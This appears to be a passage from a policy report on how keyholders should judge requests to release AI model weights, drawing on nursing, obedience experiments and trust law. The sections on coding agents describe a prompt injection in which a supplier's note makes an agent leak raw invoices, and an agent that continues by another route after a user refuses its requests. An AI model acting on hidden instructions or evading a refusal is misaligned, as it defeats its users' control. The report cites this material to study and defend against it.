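The hospital study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether independence works. Trials in simulated wards have tested it directly. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses caught more errors than nurses working alone but still missed many. In *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised trial, each nurse in a pair separately checked details such as the drug and the dose. Experienced nurses caught more errors this way, but nurses early in their careers did not. The procedure took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines and was prone to social loafing, in which people do less because somebody else is doing the same job.

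A double-check can miss an error even when the checkers discuss the step that contains it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been stopped when the double-check began. The nurses stopped none of them, although in 14 cases they had discussed the incorrect step.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers prevent more errors than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double checking, one found no link between double checking and errors, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that the review mostly showed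 a lack of good research, and that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. Both positions fit the evidence, because hardly anyone has studied independent checks in a working hospital.

Weight keyholders could easily end up doing primed checks too. If the approval software shows that two colleagues have already agreed, the third keyholder knows the expected answer before checking. A company can prevent this by hiding the votes until everyone has answered. The result for experienced nurses also suggests that independent checks help only people who know enough to spot a mistake.

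The comparison is weaker in other respects. The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* found that nurses skip or rush checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded wards, and a keyholder with twenty requests a year has few of these problems. Nurses also skip checks they consider unnecessary, which is a more likely problem for a keyholder who has never seen a bad request. The correct dose is in the patient's chart, so a nurse's task resembles that of a keyholder who checks the procedure. The hospital studies don't show whether a second person improves a judgment about somebody's purpose.

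### Programmers who approve what an AI agent does

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, often ask the user's permission before they run a command. People who answer many of these requests stop paying close attention, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

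Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

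Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. The testers knew they were in a study and had none of their own work at risk, so a programmer with a real database to lose might well do better.

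Few keyholders will face 50 requests in a sitting, so the initial catch rate of 17 per cent matters more to them than the later fall to 5 per cent. Even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, probably because everything they had seen before was routine. Keyholders will also see mostly routine requests, spread over years. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and releasing model weights surely belongs in that category.

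The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. Many probably want a different approach and have no safety concern, but they do appear to read the plans. A plan explains what the agent intends to do and is open to comment, whereas a permission request often shows one line of code. A request for weights that gives its purpose and the alternatives would be closer to a plan.

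Users who tire of approval requests also turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects, much as Bybit's signing devices did (some cases involved both). A weight keyholder who finds requests tedious may similarly agree to a standing permission, which removes the check.

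*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from trust. One participant refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the participant couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Treasury's new leadership did much the same in 2025 when it moved its hold on payments to an earlier step. A keyholder's refusal therefore needs to reach everyone else who could grant the same access.

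The experiment closest to a judging keyholder's work, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), tested requests that look proper until someone connects them with earlier events. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

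Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them improper. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
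| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would accomplish | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts better also seemed to help, but after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from about 20 points fewer improper approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 improper requests with either of the two fullest screens.

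The study was small, its volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. People who see that half the requests are bad are also likely to be more suspicious than a keyholder who has seen no bad requests for three years, so real keyholders could approve bad requests more often.

Keyholders for model weights could still make this kind of mistake. Suppose in March they let a contractor administer a data centre, and in June somebody asks to copy a model there. Each request may be reasonable, but together they give the contractor the weights. To notice this, a keyholder would need to see the March approval alongside the June request, so someone would have to attach it.

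### Milgram's experiments and their critics

Spotting a bad request doesn't help if the keyholder then approves it under pressure. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments, most of them at Yale University, in which members of the public believed they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" in the next room a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but cried out as if he had. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

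Milgram ran 23 versions, and obedience varied enormously between them. These are some of the results that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compiled from his records:

| Version | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
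| Another "teacher" gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| The participant chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 |

Two refusing colleagues cut obedience from 62.5 to 10 per cent, one of the largest effects in the whole series. Two colleagues urging the participant on raised it only to 72.5 per cent. The version in which someone else gave the shocks is worrying for keyholders, because a person who contributes one of three key shares also does only part of the act and may feel that the others are responsible for the release.

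Recordings of these experiments show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep participants going, and Milgram's notes suggest that some versions were hard to take seriously. Haslam and colleagues caution that participants who doubted the shocks were real may not have been obeying in any ordinary sense. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so small differences between versions mean little. The gap between 25 and 4 out of 40 is too large to be easily explained by chance, but it could partly reflect how the actors behaved.

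Researchers also disagree about why participants kept giving shocks. One promising explanation, according to *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), is that they dreaded a confrontation. An average of about 11 per cent completed the shocks in versions that let them stop without confronting the experimenter, compared with about 55 per cent in versions that required a confrontation. A company could therefore let keyholders send written refusals to a board secretary or outside auditor so that they don't have to refuse the chief executive in person, though this would not help much if the chief executive telephoned them afterwards.

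Grzyb and Dolinski also ran a version of the experiment in Poland, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Of the 40 participants who only tested the learner, 36 obeyed to the end, compared with 31 of the 40 who first spent about eight minutes teaching him. Those who had taught him also needed more urging from the experimenter. The researchers think teaching made people feel responsible for the learner. This would fit the idea that people refuse more readily when they feel responsible for the outcome, as a keyholder who judges requests should, but the difference in obedience was not statistically significant.

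The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed her orders in experiments on giving other people real shocks. But all 53 military officer cadets refused at least once in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a later study that gave each person dozens of separate orders. About two-thirds refused on at least a tenth of the trials for the other person's sake, a somewhat smaller share than among civilians in earlier research. People may find it easier to turn down one order than to abandon an experiment. A keyholder's situation is closer to the cadets', because a keyholder can refuse one request without resigning.

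### What people predict and what they do

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) used a request that involved no shocks and was closer to something that could happen in an office. A psychologist at the University of Palermo told students that he had kept volunteers in sensory isolation for 24 hours. He said that some had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he had stopped some from leaving when they asked. He now wanted to repeat the study for 72 hours, and told each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting others without mentioning the dangers. He then left the room to let the student think.

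Only 21 of the 100 students who faced him alone refused. None of those who agreed slipped a warning into the message. A separate group of 100 read a description of the situation, and 86 predicted they would refuse.

An earlier Dutch experiment with the same basic request found an even wider gap between what people predicted they would do and what people did. Of 149 participants, 77 per cent wrote the message, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported the researcher to an ethics committee. Of 138 other people who read about the request, 4 per cent thought they would comply. Asking people what they would do may hint to them that something is wrong, which probably widens the gap. The result is still a good reason for a company not to rely on a candidate's assurance that he or she would stand up to the chief executive.

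Other students in Palermo faced the same request under different conditions. When two actors in the room objected and refused to write, 76 of 100 students refused too. When the psychologist only mentioned that earlier students had refused, 26 did, and the difference from the original 21 could easily be chance. Among students who had just turned down an improper request from another professor, 42 refused, so practice may help. Rehearsing refusals with weight keyholders would take little effort, but the two requests in the experiment came minutes apart, and keyholders might face a real one months after rehearsing.

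Keyholders who vote through software from around the world may therefore get less courage from a colleague's refusal than they would in a meeting. But in a meeting, the first person to speak influences everyone else's judgement. A company could have keyholders record their findings alone, as the evidence from hospitals supports, and then meet to decide, because the evidence on obedience favours bringing people together when they have to refuse.

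A colleague's refusal can also stop a good request. One student in Palermo admitted wanting to write the message but refusing only because the other two had. In another version, the psychologist added that anyone who wrote it would have to attend a series of long meetings. Refusals rose to 59, and at least one student thought the research was valuable but didn't want to go to the meetings. These students refused without judging the request to be wrong.

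Some differences between the students and keyholders made refusing easier for the students, and others made it harder. The students risked almost nothing by refusing, since they had already received their four euros and would probably never see the psychologist again, while a keyholder may lose a post or a friendship. The psychologist also openly admitted, as few executives would, that he put his career above people's safety. But the students came to do as they were told, whereas a keyholder who judges requests takes the job knowing that it includes refusing. Keyholders would also have days to reflect and could call a lawyer.

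### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People behave differently when they expect to explain themselves, and their behavior also depends on what they expect to explain. Researchers such as Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguish process accountability, in which people justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they are judged only on the result. The type of accountability is a separate choice from the keyholder's role. A keyholder who judges requests could answer for how thoroughly they examined a request or for whether the release turned out well.

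Psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, describes an experiment that tracked people's eye movements as they chose which projects to fund. Those who were accountable for how they decided made better decisions and reached the best result more often. He also warns that such people may collect too much information and dwell on unimportant details.

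The advantage of process accountability doesn't extend to every kind of judgment. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. Being accountable for the process helped when people could weigh the clues one at a time, but not on more complex tasks where they had to read the clues in combination. Requests for weights often require reading clues in combination. For example, a request at three in the morning is suspicious on an ordinary day but normal during a break-in. If the request mentions a break-in that the security team knows nothing about, that is also suspicious.

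Earlier experiments also mostly used stable tasks in which good practice usually led to good results, according to *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). Luck has a larger effect on how a release of weights turns out. Thieves might break into a well-chosen data centre, while a copy made recklessly might sit unnoticed for years. In those cases, judging keyholders only by results would punish the careful decision and reward the reckless one.

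Like Utah's judges, keyholders would rarely learn that they had approved a bad request. If one approval in 200 led to a detected theft, a keyholder who approved 20 requests a year would go ten years on average before the first such theft, and until then the most lenient keyholder would look like the best.

Process accountability is therefore the better choice for keyholders, although there is little laboratory evidence for it on decisions this complex. Under this rule, keyholders record what they checked, what they asked and why they were satisfied. The review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* says that laboratory research has paid too little attention to what such rules signal about the relationship between evaluators and the people they evaluate. That relationship could determine how the rule works for keyholders. If the chief executive reads their explanations and decides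 whether to reappoint them, they will learn to write explanations the chief executive likes.

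## Trustees and escrow agents: how law writes narrow and wide duties

A company that wants to write a keyholder's duties into a contract can start from forms that lawyers have used for decades. An escrow agent holds property and releases it once the parties have met listed conditions. A bond trustee checks conditions in much the same way until the borrower defaults, and then must use its own judgment. A directed trustee follows another person's instructions. Investors who lost money on mortgages fought over bond trustees' contracts in court for years after 2008, and a badly chosen trigger for the wider duty turned out to give trustees a reason not to look for defaults.

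### Escrow agents

People use escrow when neither side of a deal wants to hand over its part first. A house buyer pays the price to an escrow agent, often a title company, which releases it to the seller once the seller has delivered the deed and met the other written conditions. In New York the agent has "a duty not to deliver the escrow to anyone except upon strict compliance" with those conditions, according to a ruling published on Leagle. The agent can't withhold the money just because the house looks overpriced, or release it early as a favour.

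An escrow agent mostly checks documents. One escrow agreement in the files of the Colorado Department of Natural Resources lets the agent treat the signature as valid and the contents as true in any notice it believes to be genuine, and doesn't require it to know any fact outside the agreement. Under terms like these, an agent who receives a builder's certificate that a bridge is finished can pay, even if a visit to the site would have shown that the bridge was never built.

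Some courts expect escrow agents to do more than follow instructions. In Arizona, an agent must also disclose facts that a reasonable agent would see as evidence of fraud on the parties, according to Riker Danzig's *Arizona Appeals Court Affirms Responsibilities of Closing Agents*. California courts also require ordinary skill and diligence, according to several rulings quoted in Talkov Law's *Escrows Can Be Negligent, Even While Following Escrow Instructions*. A keyholder who checks only the procedure could take on the Arizona duty without having to judge requests, because the duty concerns evidence the agent already has.

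If the parties disagree, the standard terms in Chicago Title's *SYFCREC 2021* (2021) let the agent keep the money until the parties jointly order its release or a court does. The agent can also start an interpleader, a lawsuit in which the holder of disputed property asks a court to decide who should get it. A Savannah bank brought one over an escrow agreement of January 1959. The Clipper chip's escrow agents had neither option, because they had to release their key components on receiving a complete form.

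### Bond trustees before and after a default

A company that borrows by selling bonds may owe money to thousands of people, most with too small a stake to watch the company closely. The bond contract, or indenture, therefore names a trustee, usually a bank, to act for them all. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 sets terms for many of these contracts in the United States. Its section on trustees, titled *Duties and responsibility of the trustee* in the U.S. Code, divides the job into two stages.

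Until the borrower defaults, the trustee is responsible only for the duties listed in the contract. It must check that the certificates and legal opinions the borrower sends have the required form. If they do, it may treat their contents as true unless it is acting in bad faith. For example, if two factories secure a company's bonds and the company wants one released so that it can sell it, the company sends the trustee an appraiser's certificate of that factory's value. The trustee confirms that this is the certificate the contract requires, but doesn't have to visit the factory.

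After a default, the trustee must use its powers with the care and skill of a prudent person managing their own affairs. The same bank, under the same contract, now has to make decisions such as whether to sue the borrower or wait. It also has 90 days to tell the bondholders about any default it knows of. Unless the default is a missed payment, the trustee's directors or senior officers may withhold the notice if they believe in good faith that withholding it is better for the bondholders.

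Under the Act, no contract clause may excuse the trustee's own negligence or wilful misconduct. A clause may excuse an honest error of judgment, but not if the trustee was negligent in finding out the facts. This comes close to process accountability, because a trustee that investigated properly can be protected even if it then made the wrong choice.

The trustee is also protected from liability if it follows, in good faith, directions on pursuing a remedy from the holders of more than half the bonds by value. Bonds that the borrower owns don't count towards the majority. A keyholder scheme should likewise bar anyone who requests the weights, or who works for the requester, from voting on the request.

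Many contracts also give the trustee a right to indemnity, a promise to cover its costs and losses. Under the usual wording, the trustee doesn't have to spend or risk its own money if it has reasonable grounds to believe that nobody will repay it. A trustee with a duty to act for bondholders may therefore wait to start until somebody guarantees its legal bills.

### Mortgage trusts and the incentive not to know

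From the early 2000s, banks sold investors shares in bundles of home loans. Justice Pitt (2022) explains in *Western & S. Life Ins. Co. v U.S. Bank N.A.* how these securities worked. A sponsor put the loans into a trust and promised that the loans met certain standards. A servicer collected the borrowers' monthly payments, and a trustee passed the money to the investors. If a loan turned out not to meet the standards, the seller had to correct the problem or buy the loan back, and usually only the trustee could sue to make the seller do so.

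Most of these trusts weren't ordinary bond issues, but their contracts copied the two stages of duty. They also defined default so that the second stage was hard to reach. Typically, a default occurred only if the servicer failed in an important duty, received written notice from someone entitled to complain, and then left the problem uncorrected for 60 days. In one contract that Pitt quotes, investors could send this notice only if they held at least 25 per cent of the votes. The trustee also had to know about the default, and under some contracts it counted as knowing only after a responsible officer had received written notice.

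Such a rule gives a trustee a reason not to investigate. Suppose a bank is trustee for 100 mortgage trusts, of which ten have a serious fault. Checking every trust costs $2 million, at $20,000 each. Each fault the bank finds obliges it to act, which costs $1 million in legal fees. It expects to recover only half of those fees, so it loses another $5 million across the ten faults. If it checks nothing, it spends nothing and its duty stays narrow. Finding the faults early might save the investors $30 million, but it would leave the bank $7 million worse off.

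In *Commerce Bank v The Bank of New York Mellon* (2016), investors argued that the bank, as trustee, should have investigated servicing misconduct that government cases had already described. New York's Appellate Division held that a trustee has no duty to "nose to the source", and that monitoring other companies is not one of its basic ministerial tasks. Investors' lawyers had written to the trustee in October 2010, but the court treated their letter as notice of events that might in time become defaults, not of an actual default.

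Judge Caproni (2017), in *Phoenix Light SF Limited v. The Bank of New York Mellon*, reached a similar result for 15 of the 20 trusts before her. The contracts for 11 of those 15 recognised only written notice of a default. She rejected the investors' argument that a trustee who actually knew of a default should have to act even without written notice. The investors also had evidence that the bank knew of widespread problems at Countrywide, the lender behind many of the loans, but they had to prove what it knew about particular loans in particular trusts.

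The German bank IKB sued U.S. Bank, the trustee, in *IKB Intl., S.A. v U.S. Bank, N.A.* In late 2009 and early 2010, U.S. Bank had written to servicers about unpaid taxes and late paperwork on foreclosed homes, and it kept a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 properties with problems. Justice Patel (2025) ruled that the letters did not establish a default, because they were generic and identified no loan or trust. The spreadsheet tied eight violations to two of the trusts, but at best it showed what the trustee knew. The contracts required the servicer to know as well, and IKB had no evidence that U.S. Bank had sent the spreadsheet to the servicers.

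A specific complaint fared little better. In April 2012 lawyers for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the largest investor in one of the trusts, accused the servicer, Wells Fargo, of breaching particular sections of the contract and asked U.S. Bank to sue. Wells Fargo denied the accusation within the 60 days it had to correct any breach. Patel held that U.S. Bank could accept the denial, because there had been no default yet and the contract allowed it to rely on certificates in the proper form. Wells Fargo's denial therefore kept the trustee's duty narrow.

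These cases concern what the contracts required, and they don't show that any trustee deliberately avoided finding out. But under these rules, a trustee that knew a lot could keep its narrow duties as long as its letters were vague.

### The trustees' defence and how the cases ended

The trustees mainly argued that they had done the job they were paid for. Katten's *Court confirms contractual limits of trustees' duties* (2018), a law firm's commentary on an earlier ruling, presents the argument that a corporate trustee's duties match the limited information and pay it receives, and that a trustee that does its own job doesn't guarantee everyone else's work. The investors in the example above could have paid the bank $7 million to check the trusts and still come out well ahead, but the contracts for the securities they bought didn't include that service.

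Pitt's ruling supports this defence. Contracts for other trusts in the same case required the trustee to make sellers buy back bad loans, so she concluded that the parties had left the duty out of the disputed contracts on purpose. She also distinguished a trustee's right to enforce a promise from a duty to enforce it, which exists only if the contract imposes one. Similarly, a clause that lets keyholders refuse improper requests does not oblige them to refuse any.

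Investors also had powers they rarely managed to use. The New York Supreme Court's *Stephen Finkelstein vs. U.S. Bank* quotes a clause under which the holders of 25 per cent of the votes could ask the trustee in writing to investigate. But a small investor would have had to find enough strangers to reach that threshold. The trustee was often better placed to notice a problem. Bank of New York Mellon, for example, acknowledged that it had agreed to review or inventory the mortgage files.

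The trustees won most of the claims in these rulings, though not all. In the Phoenix Light case, both sides agreed that five trusts had defaulted. The bank had told investors that it would dismiss the servicer if holders of 51 per cent directed it to, or had offered them a similar choice. When nobody replied, it did nothing more. Caproni left it to a jury to decide whether a prudent person would have stopped there, given what the bank knew at the time. The bank also argued that it had not been sure of an indemnity, but she found no evidence that it had worried about this when the defaults happened, and thought the argument looked like a justification made up for the lawsuit.

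Patel dismissed most of IKB's remaining claims and left a few for a jury. In Ohio, an appeals court upheld a 2017 verdict for Bank of New York Mellon because investors had not proved that the trustee knew of specific breaches or had received notice of a default (Mondaq's *Appeals court affirms BNYM defense verdict in trustee litigation*). Another investor, Royal Park, settled in 2020. Nixon Peabody's *Settlement favorable to RMBS trustee* (2020), also a law firm's view, attributes the settlement partly to the cost of proving claims in such detail.

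Courts have some ways to limit the incentive. Kramer Levin's *Some pointers for trustees from a recent RMBS case* describes the prevention doctrine, under which a trustee can't escape a duty by failing to send the notice that would have triggered it. The doctrine didn't help the Phoenix Light investors because their contracts required somebody else to send the notice. Mondaq also reported a 2016 federal ruling in Pennsylvania, which suggested that a court might sometimes hold a trustee liable for imprudence even before a default.

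### Directed trustees

In a directed trust, one person holds the property and another decides what to do with it. A parent might leave shares in a bank's care for the children and name a family friend to decide on investments. The friend is the trust director, and the bank is the directed trustee. If the friend orders the bank to put everything into one company, the bank has to do so.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, approved the *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017) and recommended that every state adopt it. Under the Act's main rule, which appears in the Utah Code's *Duty and liability of directed trustee* (2026), the trustee must take reasonable action to carry out the director's instruction and isn't liable for doing so. But the trustee must not comply if that would make the trustee guilty of wilful misconduct. The director has the same duties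 as a trustee in a similar position, according to the drafters' note in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1468*. If an investment fails because the director was careless, the beneficiaries can sue the director.

Older law required the trustee to examine each instruction. Under the Restatement Second, an influential summary of trust law, the trustee had to follow an instruction unless it broke the terms of the trust or the director's own duty to the beneficiaries. According to *If You Can't Beat 'Em, Join 'Em* (Flubacher, 2018), only Iowa fully followed that approach by 2018. The most protective of the newer statutes also free the trustee from having to monitor the director or warn the beneficiaries.

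The remaining minimum is very low. In Delaware, "wrongdoing" means malicious conduct, or conduct designed to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage, according to the Colorado Bar Association (2018). Under that definition, a trustee who merely suspected that the director was stealing, and obeyed anyway, might well be safe. The uniform act does let a trustee in reasonable doubt about its duty ask a court for instructions. Also, in the version of the act that Justia publishes, a release from liability is ineffective if the director didn't know the important facts when granting it.

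### What a keyholder's contract could borrow

| Form | Terms worth borrowing | What has to change for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow agent | Release only on strict compliance; report evidence of fraud; hold the property during a dispute | An outside body must settle disputes, because a company asking for its own weights has no rival claimant |
| Bond trustee | A narrow duty that widens after a set event; no excuse for failing to check facts; no vote for the requester | The event must not depend on what the keyholder knows, and the requester's own certificate must not settle the matter |
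| Directed trustee | The person who gives the instruction carries the full duty; no instruction can authorise wilful misconduct | The director should be an independent committee, since a keyholder directed by the chief executive is hardly a check on that person |

The bond trustee's form is probably the most useful, because most requests for weights are routine and a few are not. A company could ask its keyholders to check the procedure in ordinary cases and to judge the request after any of these events:

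1. The destination or the purpose is not on the approved list.
2. The request would change who can approve later requests, or how many approvals they need.
3. Someone asks to skip a waiting period.
4. A member of staff or an outside auditor has reported a concern about the request.
5. The keyholder has seen something that would make a reasonable person suspicious.

The first three are visible in the request itself, so a keyholder can't avoid them by not asking questions. The fourth should depend on when someone sends the report, not on when the keyholder opens it. The last, like the Arizona rule on fraud, requires no search but prevents a keyholder from ignoring what is already in plain view.

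Even a factual trigger needs exact wording. In one of IKB's trusts, it was an event of default if a rating agency downgraded the servicer by "two or more levels". Moody's had added plus and minus signs to its scale, and it downgraded the servicer from SQ1 to SQ2-minus. Patel couldn't tell from the evidence whether that was one level or two and left the question for the jury. A keyholder's contract should avoid this argument by stating that if there is any doubt whether a trigger has occurred, it will be treated as having occurred.

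A weight scheme can't rely on compensation the way bond law does. If a trustee wrongly releases a factory held as collateral, a court can estimate the loss and order the bank to pay. Money can't recover a copied model, and few individual keyholders could pay for the harm anyway. IKB's case was ten years old when Patel ruled in October 2025, which is slow but still worthwhile for an investor seeking money. A keyholder's contract has to prevent a wrongful release, so the weights should stay where they are if there is silence, an unresolved doubt or an open dispute.

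A bond trustee can cause losses by doing nothing, so the law sometimes pushes it to act. A keyholder who does nothing usually causes only a delay, unless the weights have to be moved to protect them from an intruder. The contract could therefore excuse every refusal made in good faith, but excuse an approval only if the keyholder had checked the facts. Some keyholders would refuse too often under these terms, but an approval can't be undone, and after a refusal the company could ask again with better information.

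Indemnity needs similar care. Under the usual clause, a trustee that isn't sure of repayment can decline to act. In one of the Phoenix Light trusts, Bank of New York Mellon argued that the servicer who had promised to cover its costs was also the party in breach. Keyholders could face a similar problem, as federal certifying officers do, so a company could put the money in escrow before the first request arrives. The clause should let keyholders withhold approval until the company pays for a proper examination, but never let them approve without one.

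A keyholder's contract would also have to give somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, the right to sue. Bond investors could sue, but the people a stolen model might harm are not parties to the keyholder's contract and would probably never see it. If only the company can sue its keyholders, its leadership can decline to sue over an approval it wanted and threaten to sue over a refusal.

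## What judging a request for weights would require

A contract can require keyholders to judge an unusual request, but to do so they also need facts that the requester hasn't selected, people who understand those facts, enough time, and protection if they refuse.

### A request with four hours to decide

In this invented example, the chief executive of an AI developer asks its five keyholders at two o'clock on a Tuesday to approve a copy of an unreleased model without safeguards. A government customer will use the copy at a separate site for two weeks. The chief executive wants an answer by six, and any three keyholders can approve. The head of security and the general counsel have signed the form, as company policy requires, and the site has been on the list of approved destinations since Friday.

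| | Procedure-checking keyholder | Judging keyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | The form, the signatures, the file's fingerprint and the list of approved sites | All of that, plus the contract, test results for this version, the site's access records and people who can answer questions |
| Asks | Are the signatures genuine? Does the file match the form? Is the site on the list? | Also: which agency wants the model, and why? Who controls the machines? Why is a copy necessary? What happens after two weeks? |
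| May refuse if | A signature, a match or a listing is missing | Also if an answer is missing or false, or if people the form doesn't name could take the weights |

A procedure-checking keyholder finds everything in order by twenty past two and has to approve.

A keyholder who judges the request makes the same checks and then phones the agency, using a number from its public directory because the one on the form could belong to anyone. Suppose the official who answers confirms the project. The agency wants to test how well the model finds software flaws, and it can't start before the end of the month. The keyholder then reads the contract, which shows that a private contractor runs the site and that the contractor's staff hold the administrator accounts.

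Everything on the form was true, but it left out the two most important facts: the customer didn't set the four-hour deadline, and people at a third company could copy the file. There may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps a salesperson promised an early start, and the head of security inspected the building without asking who ran it. The keyholders can refuse without deciding whether anyone meant to mislead them.

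The two-week limit is also weaker than it looks. It relies on the contractor to delete the file, and a certificate of deletion can't prove that no second copy exists. The limit would be stronger if the machines at the site lost the decryption key after two weeks, as they could under a scheme like OPAQUE's, but it would still fail if someone had extracted the weights before then.

An agency can have a legitimate interest in an unreleased model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But examining a model doesn't usually require owning a copy. The keyholders could refuse the copy and suggest that agency staff run their tests on the developer's own servers, with a log of every query. The agency would then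 get what the official described without the weights being moved.

### Facts from outside the chief executive's office

The phone call mattered because the chief executive's office had no part in it. Without a source like that, judging keyholders are in the same position as the surveillance court's judges, who heard only the government's side. Each fact they need has a usual supplier inside the company and a possible one elsewhere:

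| Fact | Who normally supplies it | A source the chief executive doesn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The chief executive's office | The customer, through contact details the keyholders find themselves |
| Recipients | The sales or legal team | The signed contract and the site's list of administrator accounts |
| Destination | The page that displays the request | The data that the keyholders' own devices are about to sign |
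| Test results | The research team | Outside evaluators who have tested the same version |
| Access logs | The security team | A second copy that goes straight to storage the company's staff can't alter |

The logs need the most preparation, because a security team that prepares an extract on request could leave things out. Keyholders also need to know what is normal before they can notice anything odd. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people have each level of access, how the company monitors them, and what security violations it has recorded. Developers would send this material to regulators in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use it as a guide. Keyholders could receive the same annex. California already requires developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and a similar duty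 in New York takes effect in January 2027. These reports would be too slow for a request with a four-hour deadline, but they would give keyholders a baseline to compare it with.

A government customer might reply that its purpose is classified. If three of the five keyholders must approve a request and only two have security clearance, at least one would have to approve without knowing the purpose. A developer that expects government work therefore needs at least three cleared keyholders, and preferably more in case one is away. If it has fewer than three, the keyholders should treat a purpose they can't learn as a reason to refuse.

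Giving keyholders more information also creates more opportunities for leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, of the British defence think tank RUSI, studied a similar problem with outside evaluators in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). The paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. It lists seven kinds of risk, including stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, and recommends giving people the least access they need for a limited time. The evaluation group METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

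Keyholders need less access than evaluators. They have to read documents and logs and ask questions, but they don't need to query the model or open the weights. The company could give them a file for each request and close it after the decision, but someone on the keyholders' side would have to keep a record of past approvals to read alongside each new request.

### Whether embedded evaluators could supply those facts

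In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Evaluators with that access could tell keyholders what a chief executive had left out of a form. By late November both companies had signed up evaluators, but none of the published terms would let them examine all of the invented request.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require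 narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. The French technology site Clubic adds, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

This team could probably find out quickly what a version without safeguards can do. It might have more trouble finding out who would receive that version, because it can't see customer data or legally privileged material, which could easily include a contract with a government agency or a lawyer's advice on it. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, according to Clubic, so it would need Anthropic's explicit permission to answer a keyholder's questions.

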